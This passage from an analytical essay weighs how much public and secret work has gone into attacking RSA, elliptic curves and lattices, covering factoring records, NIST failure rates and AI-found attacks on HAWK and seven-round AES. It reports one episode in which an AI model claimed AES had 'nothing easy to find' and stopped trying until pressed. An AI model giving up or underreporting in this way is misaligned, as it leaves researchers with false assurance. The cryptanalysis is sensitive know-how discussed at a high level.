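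The first copies to circulate had been retyped, which made some people suspect that someone had altered the text. GCHQ later put scans of some of the papers online for a while. A contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange found that the two he could compare differed from the retyped copies only in formatting and small typing errors.

These papers show a lead in designing public-key systems, but not necessarily in attacking them. Cocks estimated that an eavesdropper would need work of roughly the fourth root of N to factor N. For a 3,072-bit key, that is 768 bits of work, while cryptographers today put the figure at 128 bits. Most of the difference comes from faster factoring methods that researchers have since published.

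In his 1974 paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, Williamson observed that the system was safe only as long as nobody discovered a good algorithm for the eavesdropper's problem. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), he wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that his method was secure. He also suggested that each side could send ten numbers and combine every number from one side with every number from the other, which would give 100 keys from 20 transmissions. He felt this ought to have a flaw but could not find one, and he invited colleagues to try. His note is a dated record of a failed attack on a public-key scheme, but outsiders could not have counted it for another two decades.

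Differential cryptanalysis is a clearer case of a secret lead in attacking ciphers. The technique takes pairs of messages that differ in a known way and looks for patterns in how their encrypted forms differ, which can reveal information about the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers of DES, wrote in 1994 that his team had known of it by 1974 and had built the cipher to resist it. This helps explain why the designers would not publish all their criteria at the 1976 workshop. Schneier (2013), in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, writes that the NSA also knew of the technique in the 1970s and broke a variety of academic and commercial algorithms that outsiders had believed secure. For about 16 years, outsiders trusted several weak ciphers too much and had less reason than the insiders to trust DES.

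The agencies could not measure their own lead either. In July 1976, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept practical, but by Bomgardner's account the two managed it a month later. In 1979, the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried about outsiders finding ideas that were formerly known "(as we suppose) only to us".

### Schneier's reading of the 2013 budget

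In 2013, *The Washington Post* published a few pages of the secret US intelligence budget, which Edward Snowden had leaked. In the introduction, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote that the government was investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities" to defeat adversaries' cryptography and exploit internet traffic. Schneier responded sceptically in *Wired* that September. He expected the mathematics to remain the strongest part of any encryption system, and thought the NSA put most of its effort into easier targets such as software bugs, bad passwords, and companies willing to hand over keys.

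Schneier thought the NSA very probably had techniques unknown to academics, but doubted that they would let it read messages protected by a good symmetric cipher. Modern keys have at least 128 bits, and he estimated that trying every key is practical only for keys of somewhat under 80 bits. A secret attack would therefore have to reduce the work by at least 48 bits. The attack on DES that he used for comparison reduces it by 17 bits, and requires 70 terabytes of messages that the attacker has in both plain and encrypted form. An agency working on intercepted traffic might know only the standard opening of a Microsoft Word file.

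Schneier was less reassuring about public-key cryptography. He wrote that no theory limits how powerful the attacks can become, and that it was reasonable to assume the NSA had some techniques for elliptic curves that academics lacked. He suggested considering RSA keys of 3,072 bits and elliptic-curve keys of more than 500 bits. In *NSA*, a post from the same month, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that his instinct was to make keys ten times longer, though cryptographers kept telling him it was more complicated than that. Longer keys give some protection against hidden progress, even if no one knows how much there has been.

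The budget also gives a rough idea of the scale of secret work. The cryptologic programme had 35,000 people and $11 billion a year. Research and technology received 4 percent of the money, or $440 million, which Schneier thought was probably more than everyone else in the world spent on cryptography research. If the staff were divided in the same proportion, about 1,400 people worked in research and technology. If a tenth of them attacked public-key problems, they did 140 man-years of work each year, over eight times the 17 man-years that the designer of DES reported in total.

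Both proportions are guesses, and much of an agency's cryptanalysis has nothing to do with the problems in the study. A leaked NSA newsletter in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* describes working out how an unfamiliar cipher operates, which can take thousands of tests and months or even years. That work may let the agency decrypt messages without teaching it anything about lattices.

### Whether hidden work changes the ranking

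Suppose public work comes to 100 units for elliptic curves and 170 for lattices, matching the study's main ratio, and hidden work adds 270 units, equal to the public total. The ratio for all work, public and hidden, then depends on how the hidden work divides between the two problems.

| Division of the hidden work | Elliptic curves, total | Lattices, total | Lattices ÷ elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|---|
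| In the same proportions as public work | 200 | 340 | 1.70 |
| Half on each problem | 235 | 305 | 1.30 |
| Two thirds on elliptic curves | 280 | 260 | 0.93 |
| Two thirds on lattices | 190 | 350 | 1.84 |

Spreading the hidden work evenly changes the totals and may shrink the ratio, but it leaves lattices ahead. To reverse the order, elliptic curves must have received at least 70 more hidden units than lattices. The share this requires falls as the hidden total grows, from about 63 percent of 270 units to just over 51 percent of 2,700. With fewer than 70 hidden units, no division could reverse the order.

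Secret work is unlikely to match the public pattern, because agencies study what their employers need. Ellis acknowledged that GCHQ had not anticipated the knapsack schemes, an early family of public-key systems that turned out to be weak. Schneier (1998) noted in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British had not thought of digital signatures either. He attributed this to military life, in which people seldom need to communicate securely with strangers.

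An agency that wants to read messages also has reason to concentrate on whatever protects the most traffic. The Register (2015) reported an estimate that a machine costing a few hundred million dollars could break one 1,024-bit prime a year. These primes were used in a key-agreement method based on the finite-field discrete logarithm problem, and so many connections shared the same few primes that breaking one would expose a great deal of traffic. Nobody has shown that the NSA built the machine, but it could have afforded to from its research budget. Such spending would add to the lead that factoring and the finite-field problem already have in the public count.

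The balance of unpublished work between elliptic curves and lattices probably changed over time. According to SMBlog, the NSA urged users in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves, then in 2015 advised those who had not yet moved to hold off. In that decade it had to be sure that the curves could protect American secrets, while lattices protected very little. Later the incentive shifted towards studying lattices. Bernstein observed that NIST's post-quantum reports refer to NSA "feedback" that the public has not seen.

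It is hard to infer what the NSA found from its public conduct. In 2013, Schneier took its promotion of elliptic curves as some indication that it could break them more easily. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, draws a similar inference from the opposite behaviour, suspecting that the NSA knew of a weakness in P-256 because it left the curve off its 2015 list of algorithms for top-secret information. Wang presents this as speculation, and the NSA may equally well have left it off because it wanted a larger safety margin. As Soghoian says, only people with access to classified information know whether the NSA found the weaknesses first.

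The NSA supplied the starting values, or seeds, for the curves that NIST published in 2000, and cryptographers feared that it had chosen them to hide a weakness. They had some reason to, since the agency did plant a weakness in a random-number generator. Cook (2026) reports in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that work by Anthropic's researchers in October 2026 largely cleared the seeds.

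Hidden work could therefore easily determine which of the two problems has received more work, but it would have to be very large and very lopsided to make their totals differ by a factor of ten. For lattices to have ten times the total of elliptic curves, agencies would need to have put 830 units into lattices and none into elliptic curves, about three times all the public work on both. The reverse would take 1,600 units on elliptic curves and none on lattices, about six times the public work.

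## Evidence from computing records and the history of attacks

Outsiders can check that a problem has been solved, even though they can't check how much secret work an agency has done. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a list of challenges that RSA Security published in 1991, and nobody had publicly factored it before. Lu had run a well-known factoring method on graphics processors (GPUs), though he credited "good old paper and pencil" and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* presumed that he had been testing primes one after another. Readers could confirm his answer with a single division, without knowing how he had found it.

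*How hard have we looked?* uses such results as a second measure, separate from its research-allocation years. It compares the largest publicly solved instance of each problem with the much larger instances that protect real traffic.

### The frontier gap

The study calls this distance the frontier gap, g, and defines it as

g = log₂ W(target) − log₂ W(largest public solve)

where W is the number of operations that a cost model predicts. If the target needs 2⁷⁰ operations and the largest public solve needed 2⁶⁰, the gap is 10 bits and the target takes 1,024 times as much work. Had the record taken a day, the target would keep the same machines busy for nearly three years. A gap of 35 bits multiplies the work by about 34 billion, which would turn the same day into 94 million years.

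The study estimates that breaking P-256 would take about 2⁶⁹ times the work of the largest public solve. cryptography.consulting's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* lists the standard attack on P-256 at 2¹²⁸ operations, so the largest public solve must have taken near 2⁵⁹. The attack's work grows with the square root of the number of points on the curve, so this corresponds to a curve of roughly 118 bits.

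The gap for RSA-2048, the common 2,048-bit version of RSA, is roughly 35 bits. For ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, the study's chart covers only one run of a sieve, a large search for short distances in the lattice. The full attack takes about 500 times as much work, or roughly nine more bits. The chart's RSA gap covers a whole attack, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

Adding the nine bits still wouldn't make the two comparable, because one operation might be adding two points on a curve and another comparing two long lists of numbers. The work per operation cancels out of the formula if it is the same at the record size and the target size, but often it isn't. Lattice sieves need rapidly more memory as the problem grows, whereas the standard attack on elliptic curves can run with very little. If fetching data from a huge memory multiplied the work per operation by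 a thousand at the target size, a modelled gap of 35 bits would really be about 45.

The gap also depends on how much people have chosen to spend on setting records, so a large gap may partly reflect a lack of interest in setting them. If a sponsor spent a thousand times more than anyone has so far on solving an elliptic-curve challenge with the existing method, the gap for P-256 would fall from 69 bits to 59 without anyone learning anything new about the curve.

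### The factoring records of September 2026

Lu's record lasted 16 days. On 19 September, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used Claude to factor RSA-896 (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). RSA-896 is named for its 896 binary digits and has 270 decimal digits, 10 more than RSA-260, which is named for its decimal length.

Both results used the number field sieve, the fastest known method for ordinary computers to factor numbers of this size, rather than a new algorithm. kjfriedo reports in the Slovak-language news item *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that Lu moved the most demanding parts of an existing open-source program onto GPUs, with help from Cognition's AI coding agents. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at $414,000, and the main part took about two weeks. Lu estimated that the largest stage had become about ten times cheaper than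 with the best publicly known practice.

Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, and that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the GPUs were otherwise idle.

The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* lists these records and calculates the distance to RSA-2048 from the main term in the number field sieve's running time,

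exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. This gives 116.9 bits of work for RSA-2048 and 81.9 for RSA-896, a gap of 35.0. The last column below applies the same formula to the other records.

| Number | Size in bits | Factored | Reported computing | Gap to RSA-2048, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years | 38 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years | 36 |
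| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years | 35 |
| RSA-270 | 895 | November 2026 | no figure given | 35 |

The study's data run to 9 October, so they could include both September records. They appear to, because the study's figure of roughly 35 bits fits RSA-896 better than it fits RSA-260, and much better than it fits RSA-250. Lu factored RSA-270 in November, too late for the study, but it would not have changed the gap because it is one bit smaller than RSA-896.

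The ratio seems more robust than the work estimates behind it. Cook's *New RSA number factored*, published on the day of Lu's announcement, uses different equations that put RSA-2048 at 107 bits of work instead of 117, and RSA-260 at 74 bits instead of 80. Cook's estimate of the ratio, 2³⁴, is only about two bits from the one in the table.

The formula has worked well for small increases in the size of the number being factored. Emmanuel Thomé, one of the team that factored RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation, and the formula gives a factor of 2.6. The formula also gives 2.6 for the step from RSA-260 to RSA-896, and the reported GPU-years rose by a factor of 2.2. However, Lu and Weis may not have used the same GPUs or equally efficient code.

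The step to RSA-2048 is far longer. The best long-range test comes from Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program for an older method called the quadratic sieve. Its running times for a 100-digit number and a 155-digit number differed by a factor of about 300,000, within 50 percent of what the main term alone predicted. That is encouraging, but the factor is only 18 bits and the method is different. Thomé (2024) is more cautious in *Large-scale computations for PKC*, noting that people who attempt records often badly misjudge how much intermediate data they will have to handle, which makes predicted running times less credible. Lu's computation ended with a table of 656 million rows that the machines had to process as a whole.

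Even a large error would leave RSA-2048 out of reach of this method, since multiplying Weis's 30 GPU-years by 2³⁵ gives about a trillion GPU-years. The older 1,024-bit keys would take far less work. The formula gives about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years, which would cost around $28 million at Lu's prices. That is still in the range of "many millions of dollars" that a commenter signing as MarkH judged it would cost to factor a 1,024-bit number when Schneier (2020) posted *RSA-250 Factored*.

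The September factorisations narrowed the gap for RSA by about three bits, but they probably added nothing to the study's estimate of effort, because its four databases cover academic literature, while Lu published his account on his company's website and Weis on a personal one. The gap depends on the size of the number factored and not on the cost of the computation, so Lu's tenfold saving affected it only by making a larger record affordable.

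### What the attack-history charts measure

The frontier gap describes one moment, so the study also charts a "leading-term index" for each problem to show how attacks have changed over the decades. The formula for an attack's running time usually has one main term, which dominates as the numbers get very large, and several smaller factors that are harder to determine. The index keeps only the main term.

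The number field sieve formula above is a main term of this kind and gives an index of 117 for a 2,048-bit number. The corresponding formula for the quadratic sieve, exp(√(ln N · ln ln N)), gives 146. The arrival of the number field sieve therefore looks like a drop of 29 on a chart of this type.

An inverted version of the study's chart shows how large a problem must be for its index to reach 128. For the number field sieve, that size is about 2,540 bits. The usual key length for 128-bit security, 3,072 bits, has an index of 139, so anyone who used the chart to choose keys would make them too short. The study contains a warning against this use. The indices for different problems also aren't on the same scale. The elliptic curve index counts point additions, while the lattice index describes a search in 406 dimensions that is only part of an attack on ML-KEM.

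A flat line on these charts means that nobody has improved the main term, but attacks may still need less computing than before. The main term for the number field sieve dates from the early 1990s. In 2019, a team used 35 million hours of computing in total to factor a 795-bit number and solve a discrete logarithm of the same size. That was far less than earlier records and the usual growth in computing speed had suggested, and UC San Diego's *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* credits better algorithms for the difference. Lu's saving on RSA-260 is another example. A factor of ten equals 3.3 bits, which the index doesn't count. The study lists similar improvements for lattices, including better use of memory and ways of searching in fewer dimensions.

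Mathematicians can also learn a good deal about an attack without making it faster. Estimates of the number field sieve's running time had always depended on unproved assumptions. In November 2026, Google published AI-generated papers that proved the running time without those assumptions. Some people mistook the papers for a faster way to factor, and BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quoted a correction from the chief technology officer of the hardware company Ledger. The proof confirms the speed of a method already in use, so recommended key lengths stay the same.

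For elliptic curves, the line was flat when the study's data ended, but it was out of date less than a month later. At the end of October, researchers at Bochum published a general method whose running time grows more slowly than that of any earlier one, as kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. For a curve of b bits, it takes 2 to the power O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), where the O stands for an unspecified constant multiplier. For P-256, where b = 256, b/(log b)^(1/4) is about 152 if the logarithm is in base 2. With a multiplier of 1, the new method would be slower on this curve than the old one, which needs 2¹²⁸ operations, but with a multiplier of a half it would be enormously faster. The researchers gave no operation count for P-256, so their result, though a historic advance, doesn't by itself show whether the curve is any weaker.

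The study's 69-bit gap for P-256 assumes that the old method is the best available. By 5 December there were specific rumours of a better one, and Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, was asking how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true. A better method could shrink the gap suddenly, without anyone setting a record.

#### Why SIDH is not on the chart

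The most dramatic event in this history, the 2022 break of SIDH, has no line of its own. SIDH (supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman) is a method of agreeing on keys that David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced in 2011. It hides a secret route between elliptic curves, and the scheme SIKE was built on it. For eleven years the best published attacks took exponential time, meaning that each fixed increase in key size multiplied the work. In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE in its competition for further study. Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted the attack that broke it.

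The study puts Castryck and Decru's attack in a list of separate events, along with advances against certain finite-field discrete logarithms. Castryck and Decru reported how many minutes a program took on particular keys, which is not what an index measures. Their attack also runs in polynomial time, which is fast enough that making the keys longer does little to restore security. A line that had tracked exponential attacks since 2011 would have had to drop almost to the bottom of the chart, and the "size for index 128" would have become too large to use.

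Until that month, a chart of SIDH would have looked reassuringly stable. Bernstein and Lange had cited the same kind of stability in 2013 in support of P-256 and RSA, but the problems they described had a much longer record. Castryck and Decru broke SIDH using a 1997 theorem that had nothing to do with encryption.

The attack on SIDH also bypassed the general problem of finding a route between two curves. It depends on extra information about the secret route, which SIDH publishes so that two people can reach the same key. The attack did not solve the general problem, where that information is unavailable, so research on that problem would have been a poor guide to the safety of SIDH.

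### Forging RSA signatures without factoring

RSA has the same weakness in principle. Anyone who can factor the public number can break RSA, but nobody has proved the converse, and Cook notes that there may be a way to break it without factoring. In September 2026, researchers showed that one use of RSA can be broken without factoring.

Schneier (2026), in *New Attack Against RSA*, explains that the idea was published in 2007 and only the implementation was new. The researchers used 1,380 core-years of computing over five months to forge signatures for a 1,024-bit RSA key, without recovering the private key. The attack works only on signatures made without padding, which puts the message into a fixed format before signing. Schneier stresses that RSA is not generally used without padding. Some systems do omit it, and Ferreira (2026), in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack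 textbook RSA cryptography*, names privacy services from Apple and Cloudflare as possible targets.

Accounts of the attack's importance differed. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) quoted an Ars Technica report that the work lowered RSA's security to "an unacceptably low threshold", while Schneier called the attack "somewhat faster than factoring". The records allow a rough check. Factoring the 829-bit RSA-250 took 2,700 core-years, and the formula gives about 200 times as much, some 540,000 core-years, for a 1,024-bit number. The forgery needed about 400 times less computation than that, or 40 times less if Lu's tenfold saving would carry over to ordinary processors. This saving of five to nine bits is small beside the 35-bit gap for RSA-2048. But for a bare signature with a 1,024-bit key, it reduces the computation from an amount only a very large organisation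 could manage to an amount a well-equipped university group has already completed.

A count of work on factoring includes none of this. An attacker could forge signatures on a system that used RSA without padding even if the effort figure for factoring doubled and the frontier gap stayed at 35 bits. Both measures cover only the mathematical problem a scheme relies on, and a scheme can fail while that problem remains hard. The 19 years between the idea and the demonstration also show that a published attack may go unused for a long time because nobody has done the engineering needed to find out how much work it takes.

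### How often submitted schemes fail

Another outcome measure, which needs no cost model, is the number of schemes broken over time in a group of serious proposals. Daniel Bernsteiniused this measure in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) for the 69 submissions that NIST accepted into its post-quantum competition in 2017. He counted any break in the cryptographers' sense, whether or not the attack was practical.

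By 2023, 33 of the 69 schemes, or 48 percent, had been broken. Many were weak designs that other researchers broke quickly. When the first round ended in early 2019, 48 schemes were still unbroken, though everyone in the field had had more than a year to attack them. Researchers broke 12 of those, or 25 percent, in the next few years. The rate was higher, 36 percent, among the submissions that NIST chose for its second round. NIST may have chosen badly, but researchers also had more reason to attack schemes that were still under consideration, and some of the eliminated ones may be unbroken only because people stopped looking.

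Bernstein had helped design several of the submissions and had often criticised NIST's decisions, so he was not a neutral observer. His count is still easier to check than an estimate of effort because each break corresponds to a published attack, though people can disagree about whether a particular attack is efficient enough to count.

Later events have probably raised the rates. One of the 69 submissions was Classic McEliece, which Bernstein worked on. If the preliminary estimates for the August 2026 attack on McEliece hold for the versions submitted in 2017, the total rises to 34 of 69, or 49 percent, and the rate for schemes that survived the first round rises to 13 of 48, or 27 percent. Neither figure includes HAWK, a signature scheme that lost its likely place as a standard after an AI found an attack on it in July 2026, because its designers submitted it to a later NIST competition.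 Green wrote in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that HAWK had had "a real chance at standardization".

The 48 survivors included novel designs that few people had studied as well as schemes based on problems with decades of research behind them, so 25 or 27 percent is not the chance that ML-KEM will fail. In 2022 NIST selected four of the submissions as standards, including the ones that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and none of the four was among Bernstein's breaks. But four is a very small sample. If each had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would still survive one time in sixteen. They are also not independent, because three of the four use structured lattices and a single discovery could affect all three.

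## Evidence from AI attacks: comparing machine work with human years

Human researchers found the 33 breaks in Bernstein's count over about six years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), an AI model needed 60 hours to find a break in HAWK. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and *How hard have we looked?* offers the inference budget, the amount of AI computing that would match a given amount of human research. Inference means running a trained AI model, which companies usually charge for by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long.

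### Turning research years into a budget

A long record of failed attacks is most reassuring when nobody can suddenly put in much more effort than people already have, and until recently nobody could. IACR ePrint received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, and AI Frontiers infers that there are only a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. If 300 people gave half their time to a branch, they would do 150 years of research each calendar year. Doubling that would require training more cryptanalysts, which is much slower than renting more computers. If AI can do the work of cryptanalysts, a problem could receive decades of extra research within months, at a cost that can be estimated from an inference budget.

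In its simplest form the calculation is

B = Y × K

where B is the budget, Y is the number of years of human research, and K is the price of enough AI computing to do as much useful research as a person does in a year. K combines two assumptions, how much useful research a unit of computing yields and how much the unit costs. The table uses invented totals of 1,000 years for elliptic curves and 1,700 for lattices, which keep the study's ratio of 1.7.

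| Assumed price of one research year (K) | Budget for elliptic curves | Budget for lattices |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10 million | $17 million |
| $100,000 | $100 million | $170 million |
| $1 million | $1 billion | $1.7 billion |

If AI is ten times less productive than assumed, the budget is ten times larger. No one can use a count of papers to choose between the rows, because it contains no information about AI.

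The budget for lattices is 1.7 times the budget for elliptic curves in every row, so the conversion adds only an absolute scale to the comparison between problems. Research-allocation years are least reliable as an absolute measure. If the 1,000 years on elliptic curves represented only 400 years of full-time work, the elliptic-curve budget in the middle row would fall from $100 million to $40 million.

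K also needs a date. Computing of a given quality gets cheaper each year, while the newest models tend to use more of it per task. The models' abilities have changed even faster. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that, a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. No amount of spending would have produced useful cryptanalysis from them then, so a value of K from October 2026 could be badly out of date within months.

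There is also no single value of K for all research. AI Frontiers argues that models may be less clever than the best cryptographers but are far more persistent in working through every possible lead. If that is right, replacing a year of checking variations on known ideas takes less machine work than replacing a year of looking for a new idea. Research on any long-standing problem includes both, in proportions that nobody has measured.

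### Whether parallel copies add up

Multiplying Y by K assumes that a thousand copies of a model do a thousand times as much useful work as one. Evidence from other fields suggests that they often do less than that.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how AI models' success at hacking tasks depended on the number of tokens they could use. Each doubling of tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a $10 attempt succeeded 20 percent of the time and each doubling added five points, ten doublings would raise the success rate to 70 percent. The first doubling would cost an extra $10, and the tenth an extra $5,000 or so.

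METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with people in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent improvement. The better agents at first achieved more than people for the same money, but then stopped finding improvements. METR estimated that people became better value once the budget passed a certain level, which varied by model but was at most $3,000.

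If an agent beats a person for $1,000, a second run may not double the gain. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model. An agent that can find only some kinds of improvement finds those quickly, much as a short picker clears the low branches, and leaves little for another agent with the same limits. The models METR tested were older than the ones that ran Green's study, and METR expected agents to stop falling behind at some point. It also warned that its method suits problems on which progress is fairly smooth. Progress in cryptanalysis is often uneven. SIDH, for example, survived for eleven years before a single attack broke it.

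The effect on an inference budget depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose human years add up in full, but the output of AI copies grows only with the square root of their number. Matching 1,000 human years on elliptic curves would then take a million copy-years. At $100,000 each, the budget would be $100 billion instead of $100 million. Matching 1,700 human years on lattices would take 2.89 million copy-years, so the ratio between the two problems would rise from 1.7 to 2.9.

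Human progress probably isn't proportional to years of work either. Researchers repeat one another's failures, partly because so few publish them. If human output also grew with the square root of effort, the two effects would cancel and the simple multiplication would be right after all.

In the work on HAWK, two AI agents running the same model examined the idea that became the attack. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, the other found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that it worked. A second copy can therefore help even when it has the same training as the first, but this single example doesn't show how much a thousandth copy would add.

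### HAWK

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme that relies on a different lattice problem from ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On 14 May, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the nine candidates still in the US competition for additional signature schemes. In *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on the competition's mailing list, one contributor quoted NIST's statement that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed to be better understood.

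Anthropic sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The company had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, running as a team of agents with access to published papers and mathematical software. The one researcher supervising the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models.

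Anthropic said the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half. The Hacker News (2026) collected estimates of the work needed, and these fell by somewhat less than half, measured in bits.

| Version | Earlier estimate, in bits | New estimate, in bits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 64 | 38 | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 150 | 108 | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 288 | 182 | 37% |

The difference arises because the halved quantity determines the size of the attack's main computation, and the work doesn't shrink in exact proportion to it. The estimates may also fall further. Aumasson (2026) noted in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that Anthropic's paper includes a speculative figure of 81 bits for HAWK-512.

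HAWK-256 is a small version that its designers provided for attackers to target. Anthropic's program breaks it in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The saving of 26 bits is a factor of 67 million, so by the old estimate the same server would have needed some 28,000 years. The two larger versions, meant for actual use, are still far too hard to break.

The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic's announcement, once they had confirmed the attack. Nobody could forge a signature with the proposed keys, but HAWK's main attraction had been efficiency, and the designers said that doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive.

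Matthew Green assessed Anthropic's two results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, the same day. He considered the HAWK result much the more important, and he was most concerned that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. In his view, someone had simply done "a much more thorough job applying all of our known tools", and he thinks AI is especially well suited to that work.

If Green is right, HAWK shows that a scheme can pass two rounds of a public competition while researchers leave an available line of attack unfinished. It also suggests that AI makes the most progress per dollar on young problems, where researchers have not yet tried known methods thoroughly. Cryptanalysts have applied known methods to factoring for decades, so $100,000 spent there would probably achieve less. A factoring budget based on the value of K from HAWK would then be far too low.

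Green also thought in July that the models he had seen weren't showing the groundbreaking intuition needed for real progress against symmetric ciphers, but he stressed how quickly models were improving. By September, as AI Frontiers noted, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other result concerned the symmetric cipher AES, which scrambles data in ten rounds when the key has 128 bits. Cryptanalysts often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, or eight to ten bits, depending on how one measures the running time. This work also cost about $100,000.

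The improvement poses no threat to AES as people use it. The attack doesn't work on the full ten rounds, and even against seven it needs 2⁸⁹ cipher operations and the impossible amount of data that Callas remarked on. Cryptography Engineering called it a modest improvement on work from 2013. Green wondered how real the gain was, since nobody can run the attack to time it. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic ran a complete attack only on a miniature cipher resembling AES, with a 24-bit key, and calculated the work needed for the real cipher from measurements of separate parts.

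The two projects each cost $100,000 and found the same number of attacks, but one removed a likely standard from a government competition, while the other sped up an attack that will never take place. Cost per attack is therefore a poor measure of how much useful research the money bought.

The price also leaves out most of the human labour. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the program, but the attack on AES exists only on paper. Anthropic's model devised it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Anthropic estimates that the checking and writing took several hundred hours, partly because its researchers had to learn the subject first. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for skilled labour, 400 hours would cost $60,000, more than a third of the total for labour and computing. The Hacker News called the human cost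 the higher of the two. The human work did take longer, but it probably cost less, since it would have had to take 667 hours to match the computing bill.

Checking matters even more because most of what models produce is wrong. Green found them better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Olejnik likewise observes in *AI grinding* that it is easy to get ideas for attacks from AI and that the hard part is rejecting the bad ones. An estimate of AI productivity should therefore count the ideas that survive checking and include the effort of rejecting the rest. That effort may shrink as models take over some of the checking. Aumasson had language models look for mistakes in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of them.

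#### The attack that the model did not find

Aumasson, who designs symmetric algorithms, thought that perhaps the most significant result of the AES project was that Claude Mythos Preview had found no stronger attack on seven rounds, let alone one on the full cipher. Cryptographers reason the same way about one another's failures, but with an AI they can say how much effort went into the failure, in this case about a billion tokens of output.

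The first runs show why such failures shouldn't be given too much weight. The model reported that it had found nothing on five, six or seven rounds of AES because "there's nothing easy to find" in a cipher that had been studied so thoroughly. Anthropic's researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try. If Anthropic had stopped there, it could truthfully have reported that an advanced AI had examined AES and found nothing. The later prompts contained no cryptography, only demands for a result worth publishing, and the same model went on to improve the attack.

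The researcher also asked only for a better attack on seven rounds, so the project is reasonable evidence that a much better seven-round attack is hard to find, but weaker evidence about attacks on eight, nine or ten rounds.

Aumasson has reasons beyond this one project for expecting that AI won't break symmetric ciphers. He says their designers remove any mathematical pattern that an attacker could reason about, and that nearly all attacks on them are versions of one technique that researchers have explored at length. Finding new attacks often takes experiments that are hard to design and interpret. He adds, without giving a source, that these ciphers have received thousands of hours of scrutiny, most of it unsuccessful and therefore unpublished.

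In the same article, Aumasson predicted more broadly that language models would not break any established scheme. By December, the doubts about P-256 had made this prediction look less likely to hold than the one about symmetric ciphers.

### Sixty hours and two years

Anthropic wrote that its model improved the best attack on HAWK in "just 60 hours", although the scheme had survived two years of expert review. News coverage repeated the contrast, as in the headline of Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms that years of expert review missed* (2026). The website Live in the Future compared two and a half years of review with 60 hours and concluded that AI had been about 365 times faster.

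The calculation is correct only if the reviewers worked on HAWK day and night. Two and a half years contain about 21,900 hours, and dividing by 60 gives 365. The ratio also depends on which period is counted as the review. It would be 219 for the second round alone, which NIST gave as 18 months, and well over 400 for the nearly three years between the submission of the schemes in June 2023 and the selection of the nine.

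Nobody recorded how many hours people spent attacking HAWK. The website Live in the Future guessed that five researchers might have given it a tenth of their time, or 1.25 years (2,500 hours) of work in all. That guess lowers the ratio from 365 to 42. The website valued the human work at roughly $200,000, only about twice its estimate for AI.

The 60 hours are also elapsed time, and several agents worked at once. If, hypothetically, ten agents had worked throughout, they would have put in 600 agent-hours, and the ratio would drop from 42 to about 4. Comparing costs is fairer than comparing times, but the cost of the human work is still a guess.

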